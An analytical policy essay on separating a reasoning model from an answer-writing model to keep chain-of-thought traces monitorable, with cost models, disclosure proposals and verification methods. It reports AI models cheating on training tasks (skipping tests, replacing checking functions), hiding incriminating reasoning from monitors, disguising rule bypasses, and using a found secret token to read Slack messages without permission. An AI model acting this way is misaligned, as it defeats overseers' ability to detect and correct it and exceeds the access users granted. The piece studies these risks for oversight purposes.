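Some customers do care about traces, however. VentureBeat reported in *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* that business developers objected when Google stopped showing Gemini's raw traces, which they had used to find errors. A Google product manager replied that the change was "purely cosmetic" and did not affect the model's performance. VentureBeat saw an opportunity for open models such as DeepSeek-R1, which show their full traces. These customers wanted to read the trace,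 which a developer can allow with one model as easily as with two. Their complaints don't show that anyone would pay extra to have a separate model write the answer. A bank that ran its own monitor on the traces might, but it would first need evidence that the second model made the monitor more accurate.

### Three temptations

In March 2025, Baker and colleagues listed three reasons a developer might put pressure on reasoning traces or shorten them. All three would still apply to a developer that used a Mind and a Face.

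A developer might abandon the separation because users like to see reasoning traces, which gives it a reason to train the traces to be presentable. Baker and colleagues suggested showing users summaries instead, and companies have since sold products that do this.

A developer may also be tempted to train on the trace because doing so can improve a model's scores, as it did at first in OpenAI's experiment. Baker and colleagues warned that a developer may find it hard to tell real improvement from obfuscation. A separate Face doesn't prevent this, because the developer can still train the Mind's trace directly. A manager who sees only the scores would have a reason to approve that training.

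Finally, a developer might abandon the separation to save money on computation. Written tokens are expensive, so a developer can cut spending by making traces shorter or by doing more computation for each token, as recurrent-depth models do. In 2025, Baker and colleagues had not found that this harmed monitoring, but they were watching for it. Summaries can substitute for visible traces, but they thought these savings had no such simple substitute, and that developers might have to accept slightly weaker models or more expensive computation to keep traces monitorable.

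Nobody has measured this, but the drawbacks of separation could also grow over time if a developer adopts a design that writes down less of its reasoning. An answering model (the Face) that reads only text can't use reasoning that stays inside the reasoning model (the Mind). The developer must then either accept a less informed Face or have the Mind write out more than it needs for itself, which loses some of the saving from writing less.

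### What the developer gains for itself

Hiding the raw trace protects the developer's work from being copied by rivals, who could otherwise use the trace as training data. This protection may be worth a lot to a company that has spent heavily on teaching a model to reason. Davies and Bearman accept the risk of copying as a legitimate reason not to publish traces. They would instead give access to qualified outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers.

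Monitoring can also expose faulty training tasks early. At OpenAI, the monitor caught the model skipping tests before the researchers did, and caught it exiting early at about the same time as they did. Both tricks were so widespread that the researchers thought they would soon have noticed them anyway. The monitor was probably more useful for cheats that worked on only a few tasks, such as decompiling leftover files that contained the reference solution, or writing a new version of a whole software library to replace the functions that checked the model's work.

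A developer has good commercial reasons to find flaws in training tasks that let a model cheat. Training rewards a trick that works, so the model uses it more often, and the company pays for computation that teaches the model to cheat instead of to program. Fixing the task early saves the developer money and improves the product.

However, a developer can get at least part of each gain without separation. A developer can hide a single model's trace just as well, and compared with that option, protection from copying adds nothing to *b*. Early detection adds only as much as spillover would have taken away without separation.

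The size of this second gain is easy to illustrate with OpenAI's measurements from 2025, in which access to the trace raised the share of known cheats caught from 60% to 95%. If spillover would have destroyed a fifth of that advantage, which is purely an assumption, separation would preserve

$$0.2 \times (95-60) = 7 \text{ percentage points}$$

The private benefit to weigh against the cost of the Face is the value of catching those extra 7 cheats in every 100, not the value of monitoring as a whole. If spillover in large models is negligible, so is the private benefit. A developer could estimate *b* by training a small single model and a small separated pair on tasks with known flaws, then counting how many more cheats the monitor catches with the pair.

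### Agreements, laws and treaties

When monitorability costs a company more than it gains in return, something outside the company has to change its choice. Delaney and colleagues discuss three options: voluntary commitments between companies, domestic rules and international agreements. Which of these a country needs depends on how the cost to developers compares with the value to society.

Voluntary commitments have the best chance when separation has only small drawbacks. They can work even in the first version of the game, because developers release one model after another. A developer that breaks the agreement gets 3 from its next model instead of 1. If its rival then stops using separation too, both get 0 from every later model instead of 1. The developer gains 2 points once and loses 1 on each later model, so it does better by keeping the agreement if it expects the agreement to cover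 at least three more models after that. But if the rival takes three models to notice, the developer gains 6 points before it loses any, which makes cheating far more tempting. Voluntary agreements therefore depend on quick and reliable detection.

Domestic rules change the payoffs directly. In the example, a penalty of more than 2 points for refusing to separate the models would make separation the better choice whatever the rival did. A government could get the same result by paying more for separated systems, or by buying only those. But domestic rules would not bind foreign developers, and governments may worry that advanced research will move abroad. An international agreement would deal with this, but it would be the hardest of the three to negotiate. Pachocki has also called for international coordination on AI safety in "An Alien Mind", an essay on OpenAI's alignment blog.

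The Institute's researchers worried mainly that developers would switch to models that reason in internal vectors, the lists of numbers inside a network, instead of text. Forgoing such models would be a larger sacrifice than adding a second model. The researchers informally asked some technical AI safety researchers how much efficiency the switch would gain by the time AI reached roughly human-level general ability. The median answer was tenfold, but answers varied enormously. One of the report's authors guessed that companies would give up readable reasoning if it made their models more than about three times less efficient.

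Neither number is an estimate for separation, which keeps the reasoning in text and adds a model to read it. A Face of equal size that keeps its cache at most roughly doubles the number of operations, which is below the guessed limit. This is only mildly reassuring, because companies might accept a threefold penalty to keep the only readable record of a model's reasoning but refuse to pay 20% extra for a small improvement in that record.

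The same author worried that if companies avoided vector reasoning for a few years and then gave up that restraint, they could suddenly apply large amounts of computing power to the newly allowed designs, and capabilities might jump dangerously. Separation carries much less of this risk, because a developer that drops its Face frees only the computation the Face was using.

### What developers have promised

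Industry statements from 2025 and 2026 include several commitments to keep traces monitorable. These are mostly about how developers train and test models, and none of those described here requires separate weights. In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues, who included researchers from several competing laboratories, asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. OpenAI's stated policy is to avoid grading traces during reinforcement learning, though it has sometimes done so by accident.

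The nearest thing to a shared industry standard is an issue brief published in January 2026 by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers. The Forum recommends that developers publish evaluations of monitorability. It also recommends that, "all else equal", they avoid training traces to "look nice" and prefer designs that need a written trace for long reasoning. For example, a company might reject a change that would make its model slightly more capable but its traces much harder to read. The Forum adds that other considerations may override several of these recommendations. It declines to recommend public disclosure of raw traces, so that developers don't come under outside pressure to tidy them up.

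The Forum's norm is that developers should avoid training the trace "for purposes other than producing better outputs and actions". A developer that rewards a single model for presentable answers is trying to produce better outputs, so it could comply with the norm and still cause feedback spillover. Both reward targeting and separate weights go beyond what the Forum asks, with separate weights going further.

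Reporting requirements have developed faster than limits on training. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers report monitorability in filings to the EU's AI Office. The regulator could learn of a decline from such a filing, but filing doesn't oblige a developer to use separate models for reasoning and answers.

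Two disclosure proposals from late 2026 would give outsiders more information. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would have companies report the "opaque serial depth" of their models, which is the length of the longest computation they can do without readable intermediate steps. Companies would report this for every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including internal prototypes. They would also publish a policy on how they trade performance against monitorability, and disclose whether agents receive parts of one another's KV caches. The KV cache requirement might also apply to a Face that reads the Mind's cache.

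Davies and Bearman propose that developers disclose five things: outside access to raw traces along with details of the model's design, how readable the traces are, how faithfully they reflect the model's reasoning, how often the monitor misses harmful behaviour, and how much reading the trace improves monitoring. They audited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and judged that all three had fully disclosed the last and partly disclosed the other four. But the companies use different tests, so outsiders can't easily compare the results.

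None of the five disclosures would show whether a different model had written the answer. A company could score well with one model and badly with two. This is sensible for most purposes, because the public cares more about whether monitoring works than about how the developer achieved it. But a developer therefore gets no credit for separation unless the second model improves its results.

### How an outsider could check

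If a company promised to use separation, an outsider would need to check that the Face writes the answers, that the answer's appearance score never trains the Mind, and that nobody later merges the two models or trains one on the other's output. A customer can't check any of this by asking questions through the normal interface, because a single model can produce the same answer as two separate ones, and a summary doesn't show which weights wrote it.

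An evaluator with access to the weights could check which model writes the answers. It could run the declared Face on the stored prompts and traces from a random sample of real requests, and see whether the Face assigns the expected probabilities to the answers that users received. If another model wrote the answers, the Face would usually assign some of their words far lower probabilities than those in the service's records.

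Checking reward targeting would also require access to the training system. The evaluator could pick a stored batch of attempts, change only the appearance scores and rerun the update from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights. If the developer had told the truth, the Mind's new weights would be the same both times, apart from small numerical differences, but the Face's weights should change. This test would work only if the developer records the two scores separately.

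Verifying one batch doesn't prove that the developer reported the whole training run honestly. The developer would also have to keep a complete sequence of checkpoints, with a digital fingerprint of each. The evaluator could then choose which steps to repeat and confirm that the last checkpoint was the model on sale. No company is known to offer outsiders this exact test, and repeating even a small fraction of a large training run would be expensive.

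Davies and Bearman rated 21 possible disclosures from 1 to 5 on each of five qualities. Optimization pressure on traces got the top score for how much it would reveal and the lowest for how easily an outsider could verify it. Its total of 12 out of 25 was among the lowest. They also thought developers would be reluctant to disclose anything about their training methods, which are valuable trade secrets.

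Redwood Research suggests a cheaper way to verify claims about a model's design. Without seeing the design, a third party could interview employees and give them a way to report false statements. This method could also verify separation, since several engineers would have to know which scores train which weights. But employees would need to feel safe talking, and recent events at OpenAI may discourage them.

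Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who are listed first on the 2025 paper on monitorability. Korbak believed OpenAI had fired him for raising concerns about the loss of monitorability. Balesni wrote that the three had been pushing for industry-wide commitments, which required daily contact with outside organizations. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and that the firings were unrelated to raising safety concerns. Understanding AI points out that other employees can't tell which account is true, so they may hesitate to speak up either way.

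Outside assessors are gaining more access to developers' internal models. In a pilot assessment in early 2026, participating developers shared raw traces from these models with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by Zvi, describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four independent assessors in November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, with access to selected checkpoints, relevant training data and records of changes to training. They will assess several claims, including that training did not give models an incentive to subvert oversight and that the reasoning behind any such subversion would be detectable. OpenAI describes the assessments as complementing its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe.

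This is close to the access an evaluator would need to check the separation, but the agreements limit what Apollo can publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it. Zvi argues that the arrangement also falls short of Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

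Anthropic has promised evaluators access comparable to an employee's and named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. But Anthropic will pay for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In both cases, the developer chose to let the evaluators in and helped set the terms. In a paper on auditing AI companies, Brundage et al. (2026) conclude that outsiders still lack reliable ways to judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate.

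Outsiders can also review evidence that a company has produced. Redwood did this when OpenAI published its analysis of the accidental grading of traces, and Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI. Such a review takes far fewer resources than placing evaluators inside a company, but it can't uncover an error that the company has missed or left out.

A regulator might avoid many of these difficulties by setting a standard for results instead of requiring a particular design. *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* (2026), an online proposal, would stop a developer from scaling up its models if determined testers could get a model to fool its monitor. The developer could resume after improving the monitor or reversing whatever had made the chain of thought less readable. Under this rule, a company would pay for a second set of weights only if that were the cheapest way to pass.

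## Deciding whether separation is worth its cost

A company that wants to keep its traces monitorable while giving up as little as possible needs to know what each option sacrifices, and it needs a common measure of how monitorable each option makes the traces. Researchers at OpenAI call the sacrifice a "monitorability tax" and have used the term in two ways.

### Two meanings of the monitorability tax

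In March 2025, Baker and colleagues used the term "monitorability tax" for anything a developer gives up by keeping strong optimization pressure off the chain of thought, but they did not estimate its size. In this broad sense, the tax includes the computation used by the Face, the model that writes the answer, and any accuracy lost when the reasoning is handed to it.

In December 2025, OpenAI applied the term to a trade-off its researchers had measured for the paper *Monitoring Monitorability*. They trained a family of models with pretraining compute spanning two orders of magnitude, then gave each the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and coding tasks. They ran every model at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that affects how long a model reasons, and compared models that did equally well on standard ability tests.

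In general, a smaller model that reasoned for longer was easier to monitor than an equally capable larger model that reasoned briefly. A larger model does more computation per token, so it can do more of its reasoning in its activations, outside the trace that a monitor reads. But the smaller model's longer trace takes more computation in total, and this extra computation is the tax. If the developer instead used the same computation to let the larger model reason for longer, it would get a slightly more capable model that is harder to monitor, so the tax can also be a small loss of ability.

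Suppose a large model writes a trace of 2,000 tokens, and a model a quarter of its size needs 16,000 tokens to do as well. By the operation count used earlier, the smaller model's trace takes twice as much computation. If the large model writes 100 tokens per second and the small one 200, the user waits 80 seconds for the trace instead of 20. OpenAI left waiting time out of its comparison.

OpenAI trained each model only once, so chance may explain why one mid-sized model was far off the trend in monitorability. The tests of ability also resembled the training tasks, so the trade-off might differ on unfamiliar tasks.

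### How g-mean² scores a monitor

OpenAI measures monitorability with a score called g-mean². It multiplies the true positive rate (TPR), the share of real cases that a monitor flags, by the true negative rate (TNR), the share of other cases that it correctly lets through:

$$\text{g-mean}^2=\text{TPR}\times\text{TNR}$$

A monitor that flags 90% of cheats and lets through 80% of honest attempts scores 0.72. One that flags nothing scores 0, although it would be right 99% of the time if 1% of attempts were cheats. One that flags everything also scores 0, and one that flags a random half of attempts scores 0.25.

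Some tests plant a hint and measure whether the monitor can tell that the hint influenced the answer. The score should allow for the chance that the model would have given the hinted answer anyway. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this by running the model 30 times with the hint and 30 times without. If the model gives the hinted answer 80% of the time with the hint and 20% without, the hint accounts for 60 of the 80 percentage points, or three-quarters of those answers, and the score reflects that share.

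When a hint has no real effect, chance makes it look effective about half the time, and a monitor then gets a poor score for missing an influence that didn't exist. OpenAI now uses 60% of the runs to decide whether a hint had a clear effect and computes the score from the rest. Using the same runs for both would favour hints that looked effective by luck.

### Other ways to protect the trace

Leaving traces ungraded is the usual starting point, and Guan and colleagues describe it as OpenAI's aim. It needs no extra computation, but the developer gives up the early gains in honest performance that Baker and colleagues got by training against a monitor. The rule is also hard to keep, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have broken it by accident. Keeping it does not prevent feedback spillover either.

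Reward targeting adds nothing to the cost of serving users, but it doesn't address spillover through shared weights, and it lowered the reward in the hint task. The case for a second set of weights must rest on what it would add to reward targeting.

A developer could instead spend the money for a separate Face on longer reasoning. At the list prices used earlier, a Face as large as the Mind adds 1.8 cents to the worked case, which would buy another 1,800 tokens of trace, or 22% more reasoning for a monitor to read. Nobody has compared the two options, but the evidence that longer traces are easier to monitor comes from much larger models than the evidence for separation does.

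Some developers penalize long traces during training to save money. OpenAI lists limits on reasoning among the ways reinforcement learning might harm monitorability, because such limits give the model an incentive to reason less. Developers who drop the penalty pay for longer traces, some of which will be padding. The published results don't isolate how much the penalty harms monitorability.

Follow-up questions cost money only when the developer uses them. After the model answers, the developer asks it a question, such as whether it used a hint, and the monitor reads the new reasoning trace. OpenAI found that this generally improved monitorability, mostly where the model had originally reasoned little. The new traces revealed more than the model's answers to the follow-up questions. OpenAI describes these results as preliminary.

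It may also be possible to repair monitorability after it has been damaged. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) presents a method that trains models to keep information about the output in their traces, without specifying which behaviours a monitor will look for. The method substantially restored monitorability in models where it had been degraded by compression, by direct pressure from a monitor, or by training that had changed their behaviour in unrelated contexts. It also helped monitors predict the safety behaviour of undamaged models on three benchmarks. If the method works on frontier models, preventing the damage will be worth less. But the method deliberately puts optimization pressure on traces, which the other measures try to avoid.

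| Measure | What it protects against | Main extra cost | How well tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungraded trace | Direct pressure on the trace | Filters or summaries for users | OpenAI showed that direct pressure can cause obfuscation |
| Reward targeting alone | Rewards for traces that lead to presentable answers | Nothing when serving; some reward lost in the hint task | Three tasks, small models |
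| Separate weights with reward targeting | The same, plus habits that spread through shared weights | About 20% at list prices with an equal Face; possibly worse answers | Three tasks, small models |
| Smaller model, longer reasoning | Reasoning that stays in the activations | More computation, longer waits or a small loss of ability | One family of OpenAI models |
| No length penalty | An incentive to write less | Longer traces | Indirect evidence only |
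| Follow-up questions | Gaps in the original trace | Computation for each question | Preliminary tests on four OpenAI models |
| Post-training for monitorability | Damage already done | More training, and pressure on the trace | Deliberately damaged models and three benchmarks |

A developer can combine most of these. A separated Mind can reason for longer, for example, and a monitor can ask it follow-up questions.

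### Whether frontier models need separation

The evidence of spillover comes from models with at most 14 billion parameters. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented on the research note by lukemarks and colleagues that the cheat took little or no reasoning, and that a model trained on a single task could learn tricks specific to it. The follow-up paper used three tasks, which partly addresses the second concern. But reading a script or following a hint is still easy enough to do without writing anything down, while frontier developers worry most about behaviour that takes more planning.

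OpenAI measured monitorability during two frontier reinforcement-learning runs and found that it rose in the early steps and then changed little. One test, in which the model might deliberately give wrong answers, appeared to show a drop late in a run, but Guan and colleagues later traced this to noise. Once they filtered out hints with no clear effect, too few cases remained after about step 600 to report a score.

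This is compatible with the small-model results. OpenAI followed two runs without varying the pressure on answers, so it could not measure the effect of that pressure. In the small models, the information that disappeared from the trace was what the developer had penalized in the answer. If a frontier developer penalizes answers for admitting that the model skipped a check, the traces might stop mentioning skipped checks but remain easy to monitor for everything else. An average over OpenAI's 24 test environments might then hardly change. To find spillover, a developer has to look in the trace for the specific things its answer graders penalize.

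#### The accidental grading of traces

An error at OpenAI provided some evidence about the effect of weak direct pressure. The company scanned earlier training runs with a system it had built to detect training on traces, and found that some graders, the models that score attempts during training, had been able to read traces. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the trajectories (complete attempts at a task). This share, like the 8% that Redwood Research cited for Anthropic's error, doesn't show how much the traces influenced the scores.

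Redwood Research reviewed the evidence that OpenAI published in 2026. OpenAI compared graders with and without access to traces and found no easily measured effect on the rewards. It also found that the monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. It repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Finally, it described experiments in which researchers deliberately put pressure on traces. All but one of these involved more affected samples than any released model had, and the pressure still wasn't enough to change the properties the researchers measured.

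OpenAI concluded that the error probably had no substantial effects. Redwood estimated that the evidence removed 80% of the additional concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models.

The remaining concern is about rare statements. Redwood imagines a model that mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, or 15 in every million overall, and a grader that lowers the score only in those cases. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal without any change in its average monitorability. Redwood put the chance that something like this had happened at roughly 3%.

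Such a small share could still matter because frontier training is so large. OpenAI's comparison could not rule out that access to traces had changed the grader's verdict 1% of the time. If the whole run involved ten trillion tokens, which is Redwood's guess, the number affected could be as high as

$$0.01\times 0.015\times 10^{13}=1.5\times 10^{9}$$

Redwood considered it very plausible that other mechanisms had affected monitorability more than this accident had, including spillover and training new models on the output of older ones whose traces are already less informative. Spillover could also affect much more of training than the accident did, because the faulty grader scored 1.5% of trajectories, while a developer may score how answers look in a large part of its training.

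#### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

The reassuring results from 2025 did not hold for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its traces. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that a monitor that read only the trace had a lower g-mean² with Astra than with Sol at most trace lengths, though the gap narrowed as traces got longer. A monitor that read everything also generally did worse with Astra, but one that read only the actions did better.

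Most of the decline comes from Astra writing less. At medium reasoning effort, its traces are much shorter than Sol's, and more of them are empty or nearly empty. Astra also depends less on a trace to solve problems. The UK's AI Security Institute tested both models on mathematics problems without a trace. The difficulty at which each model succeeded half the time, measured as a time horizon, was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. The Institute noted that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training.

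Separation would do little about this. The Mind might write more because the Face needs its written reasoning, but a Face as capable as Astra could often solve the problem itself. Longer reasoning looks more useful, since the gap between the models largely closed on three of the tests when OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length.

Part of the remaining difference resembles what spillover might produce. When a coding task was impossible without breaking a rule, Astra often described its workaround as normal code organization, while Sol was more explicit about bypassing the rule. On some health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its traces gave reasons that appeared independent of that opinion. OpenAI cautions that the mild wording in the coding tasks is not necessarily deliberate concealment. Training answers to be presentable could encourage such wording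 in traces, but nobody has tested whether it did here.

The underlying cause is unknown. OpenAI's clearest statements about causes concern a related change, Astra's greater ability to control what it writes in its trace. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed arbitrary instructions about the trace 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol. OpenAI is fairly confident that significant direct grading of traces did not cause this change, and quite confident that changes to the architecture did not either. It also found that control over the trace rises with the ability to work without one. Spillover could still be a cause, because it can happen without direct grading.

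Outside concern has focused on Astra's architecture. Fortune (2026) reported that several experts were worried less about Astra's own traces than about the precedent, because other companies might take the design further. Astra therefore shows that monitorability can fall in frontier models, but it offers little support for separating reasoning from answers as the remedy.

### A break-even rule

Let *C* be the yearly cost of separation, *L* the size of a serious loss and Δ*p* the amount by which separation reduces the chance of that loss each year. Separation pays for itself when

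$$\Delta p\times L>C$$

With an assumed cost of $50 million a year and an assumed loss of $10 billion, separation breaks even if it cuts the yearly chance of the loss by 0.5 percentage points, for example from 2% to 1.5%.

The more a company spends on running its models, the more separation must reduce the chance of the loss to justify its cost. A 20% premium comes to $50 million a year for a company that spends $250 million. A company that spends $5 billion would pay $1 billion and would need a reduction of 10 percentage points, which is impossible if the chance of the loss is only 2%. If the Face could reuse the Mind's cache, the larger company's premium would fall to about 2%, or $100 million, and the reduction needed would fall to 1 percentage point.

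Few people could estimate Δ*p* directly. It helps to break it into the chance that a model attempts something that would cause the loss, the increase in the share of attempts the monitor catches, and the chance that staff act in time when it catches one:

$$\Delta p = q\times d\times h$$

Suppose that *q* is 5% a year, *h* is 50%, and *d* is 7 percentage points, as in the earlier illustration, where spillover would have destroyed a fifth of the advantage of reading traces. Then Δ*p* is 0.175 percentage points, worth $17.5 million a year, which doesn't cover a cost of $50 million. To break even, separation would have to raise the share of attempts caught by 20 percentage points.

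The right value of *d* also depends on the kind of loss. According to the system card, a monitor that sees only actions can catch many highly destructive acts, because the acts are incriminating on their own. Reading the trace matters more when the behaviour is subtle, such as when a model deliberately does poor work on safety research. A developer concerned mainly about a model deleting customers' data should therefore expect less benefit from separation than one concerned about sabotaged research.

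The calculation also has to include the whole loss that the decision-maker would bear. A developer that would bear only a fifth of the $10 billion needs a reduction of 2.5 points to justify the same spending. A government would count the full amount, so the two could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

#### When a cheaper measure comes first

So far the comparison has been with doing nothing. Suppose the alternative is instead reward targeting alone, which costs $5 million a year in extra development work and already provides most of the reduction.

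| | Yearly cost | Reduction in the chance of loss | Value of the reduction | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward targeting alone | $5 million | 0.4 points | $40 million | $35 million |
| Separate weights with reward targeting | $50 million | 0.5 points | $50 million | $0 |
| What the separate weights add | $45 million | 0.1 points | $10 million | −$35 million |

The full arrangement still breaks even compared with doing nothing, but the second set of weights costs $45 million and yields only $10 million in benefit. To justify that cost, the separate weights would have to remove 0.45 points of risk beyond what reward targeting removes. The same test applies if the developer first adopts longer reasoning or follow-up questions.

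#### The value of finding out

A developer that doesn't know how much spillover occurs in its models may do better to test for it before deciding. Suppose there is a 20% chance that spillover is serious, in which case separation would cut the risk by 2 points, worth $200 million a year. Otherwise, separation would achieve nothing. Its average value is then $40 million a year, so the developer should decline it at a price of $50 million.

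With a reliable test, the developer would pay for separation only if spillover is serious, and would gain $150 million a year in that case. The average gain over both possibilities is $30 million a year, so the developer could spend up to that much on testing for each year the result remains valid. An unreliable test would be worth less.

The experiment would train four versions of a model, with shared or separate weights and with or without reward targeting. The answer grader would penalize a behaviour that the developer can count independently. The developer would then calculate g-mean² for a monitor that checks each version's traces for that behaviour. The small-model trials had a similar design, but nobody seems to have published such an experiment on a frontier model.

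### Using separation only in some places

A developer who tries to save money by using a Face only where the stakes are high still has to train a Mind without the appearance score, because spillover happens during training. If an ordinary model has already learned to leave things out of its traces, giving those traces to a Face later won't restore what is missing. The training cost therefore doesn't fall when the Face handles less traffic.

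Suppose that $10 million of the $50 million goes on training and testing and $40 million on serving, and that high-stakes agents account for a tenth of the serving cost. Restricting separation to those agents would then cost $14 million. If they carry 80% of the risk, the risk reduction falls only from 0.5 points to 0.4, which is still worth $40 million, so this is much better value than separation everywhere. But if reward targeting alone would remove 0.32 of those 0.4 points for $5 million, the separate weights would add $8 million of benefit for another $9 million, slightly less than they cost.

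Using separate models only for high-stakes tasks would leave ordinary chat and low-stakes agents exposed to spillover, and the developer would have to predict which tasks were dangerous. In one case from OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work, the user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission. A system that assigned tasks by their apparent risk would probably have classed this request as low-stakes. OpenAI's misalignment monitoring of Astra instead covers all external use of tools, at what OpenAI calls "significant compute cost". Separation could also cover all external tool use, but it would then apply to far more traffic.

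A developer could also use separation only in training. A Mind and a Face would work through the training tasks, and the developer would read the Mind's traces to find tasks that reward cheating. After fixing those tasks, it would train and release an ordinary single model. This avoids the serving cost and could catch faults that would otherwise affect the product. But the released model would learn from scores on its own answers, so spillover could still make its traces less informative to a monitor in everyday use. It might also develop faults that the Mind never had.

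Releasing the Mind by itself would avoid training another model, but its answers would be unpolished. If the developer then trained it to write better answers, the appearance score would affect the weights that produce the trace, and the protection would start to weaken.

Unpolished answers matter less inside the developer's own company. A developer could use a Mind without a Face for its internal coding and research agents and score them only on whether they complete their tasks. This would not protect customers' traffic, but the internal agents would need neither a second model nor an appearance score. The developer would have to keep employees' ratings of how pleasant the agents are to work with out of the training reward.
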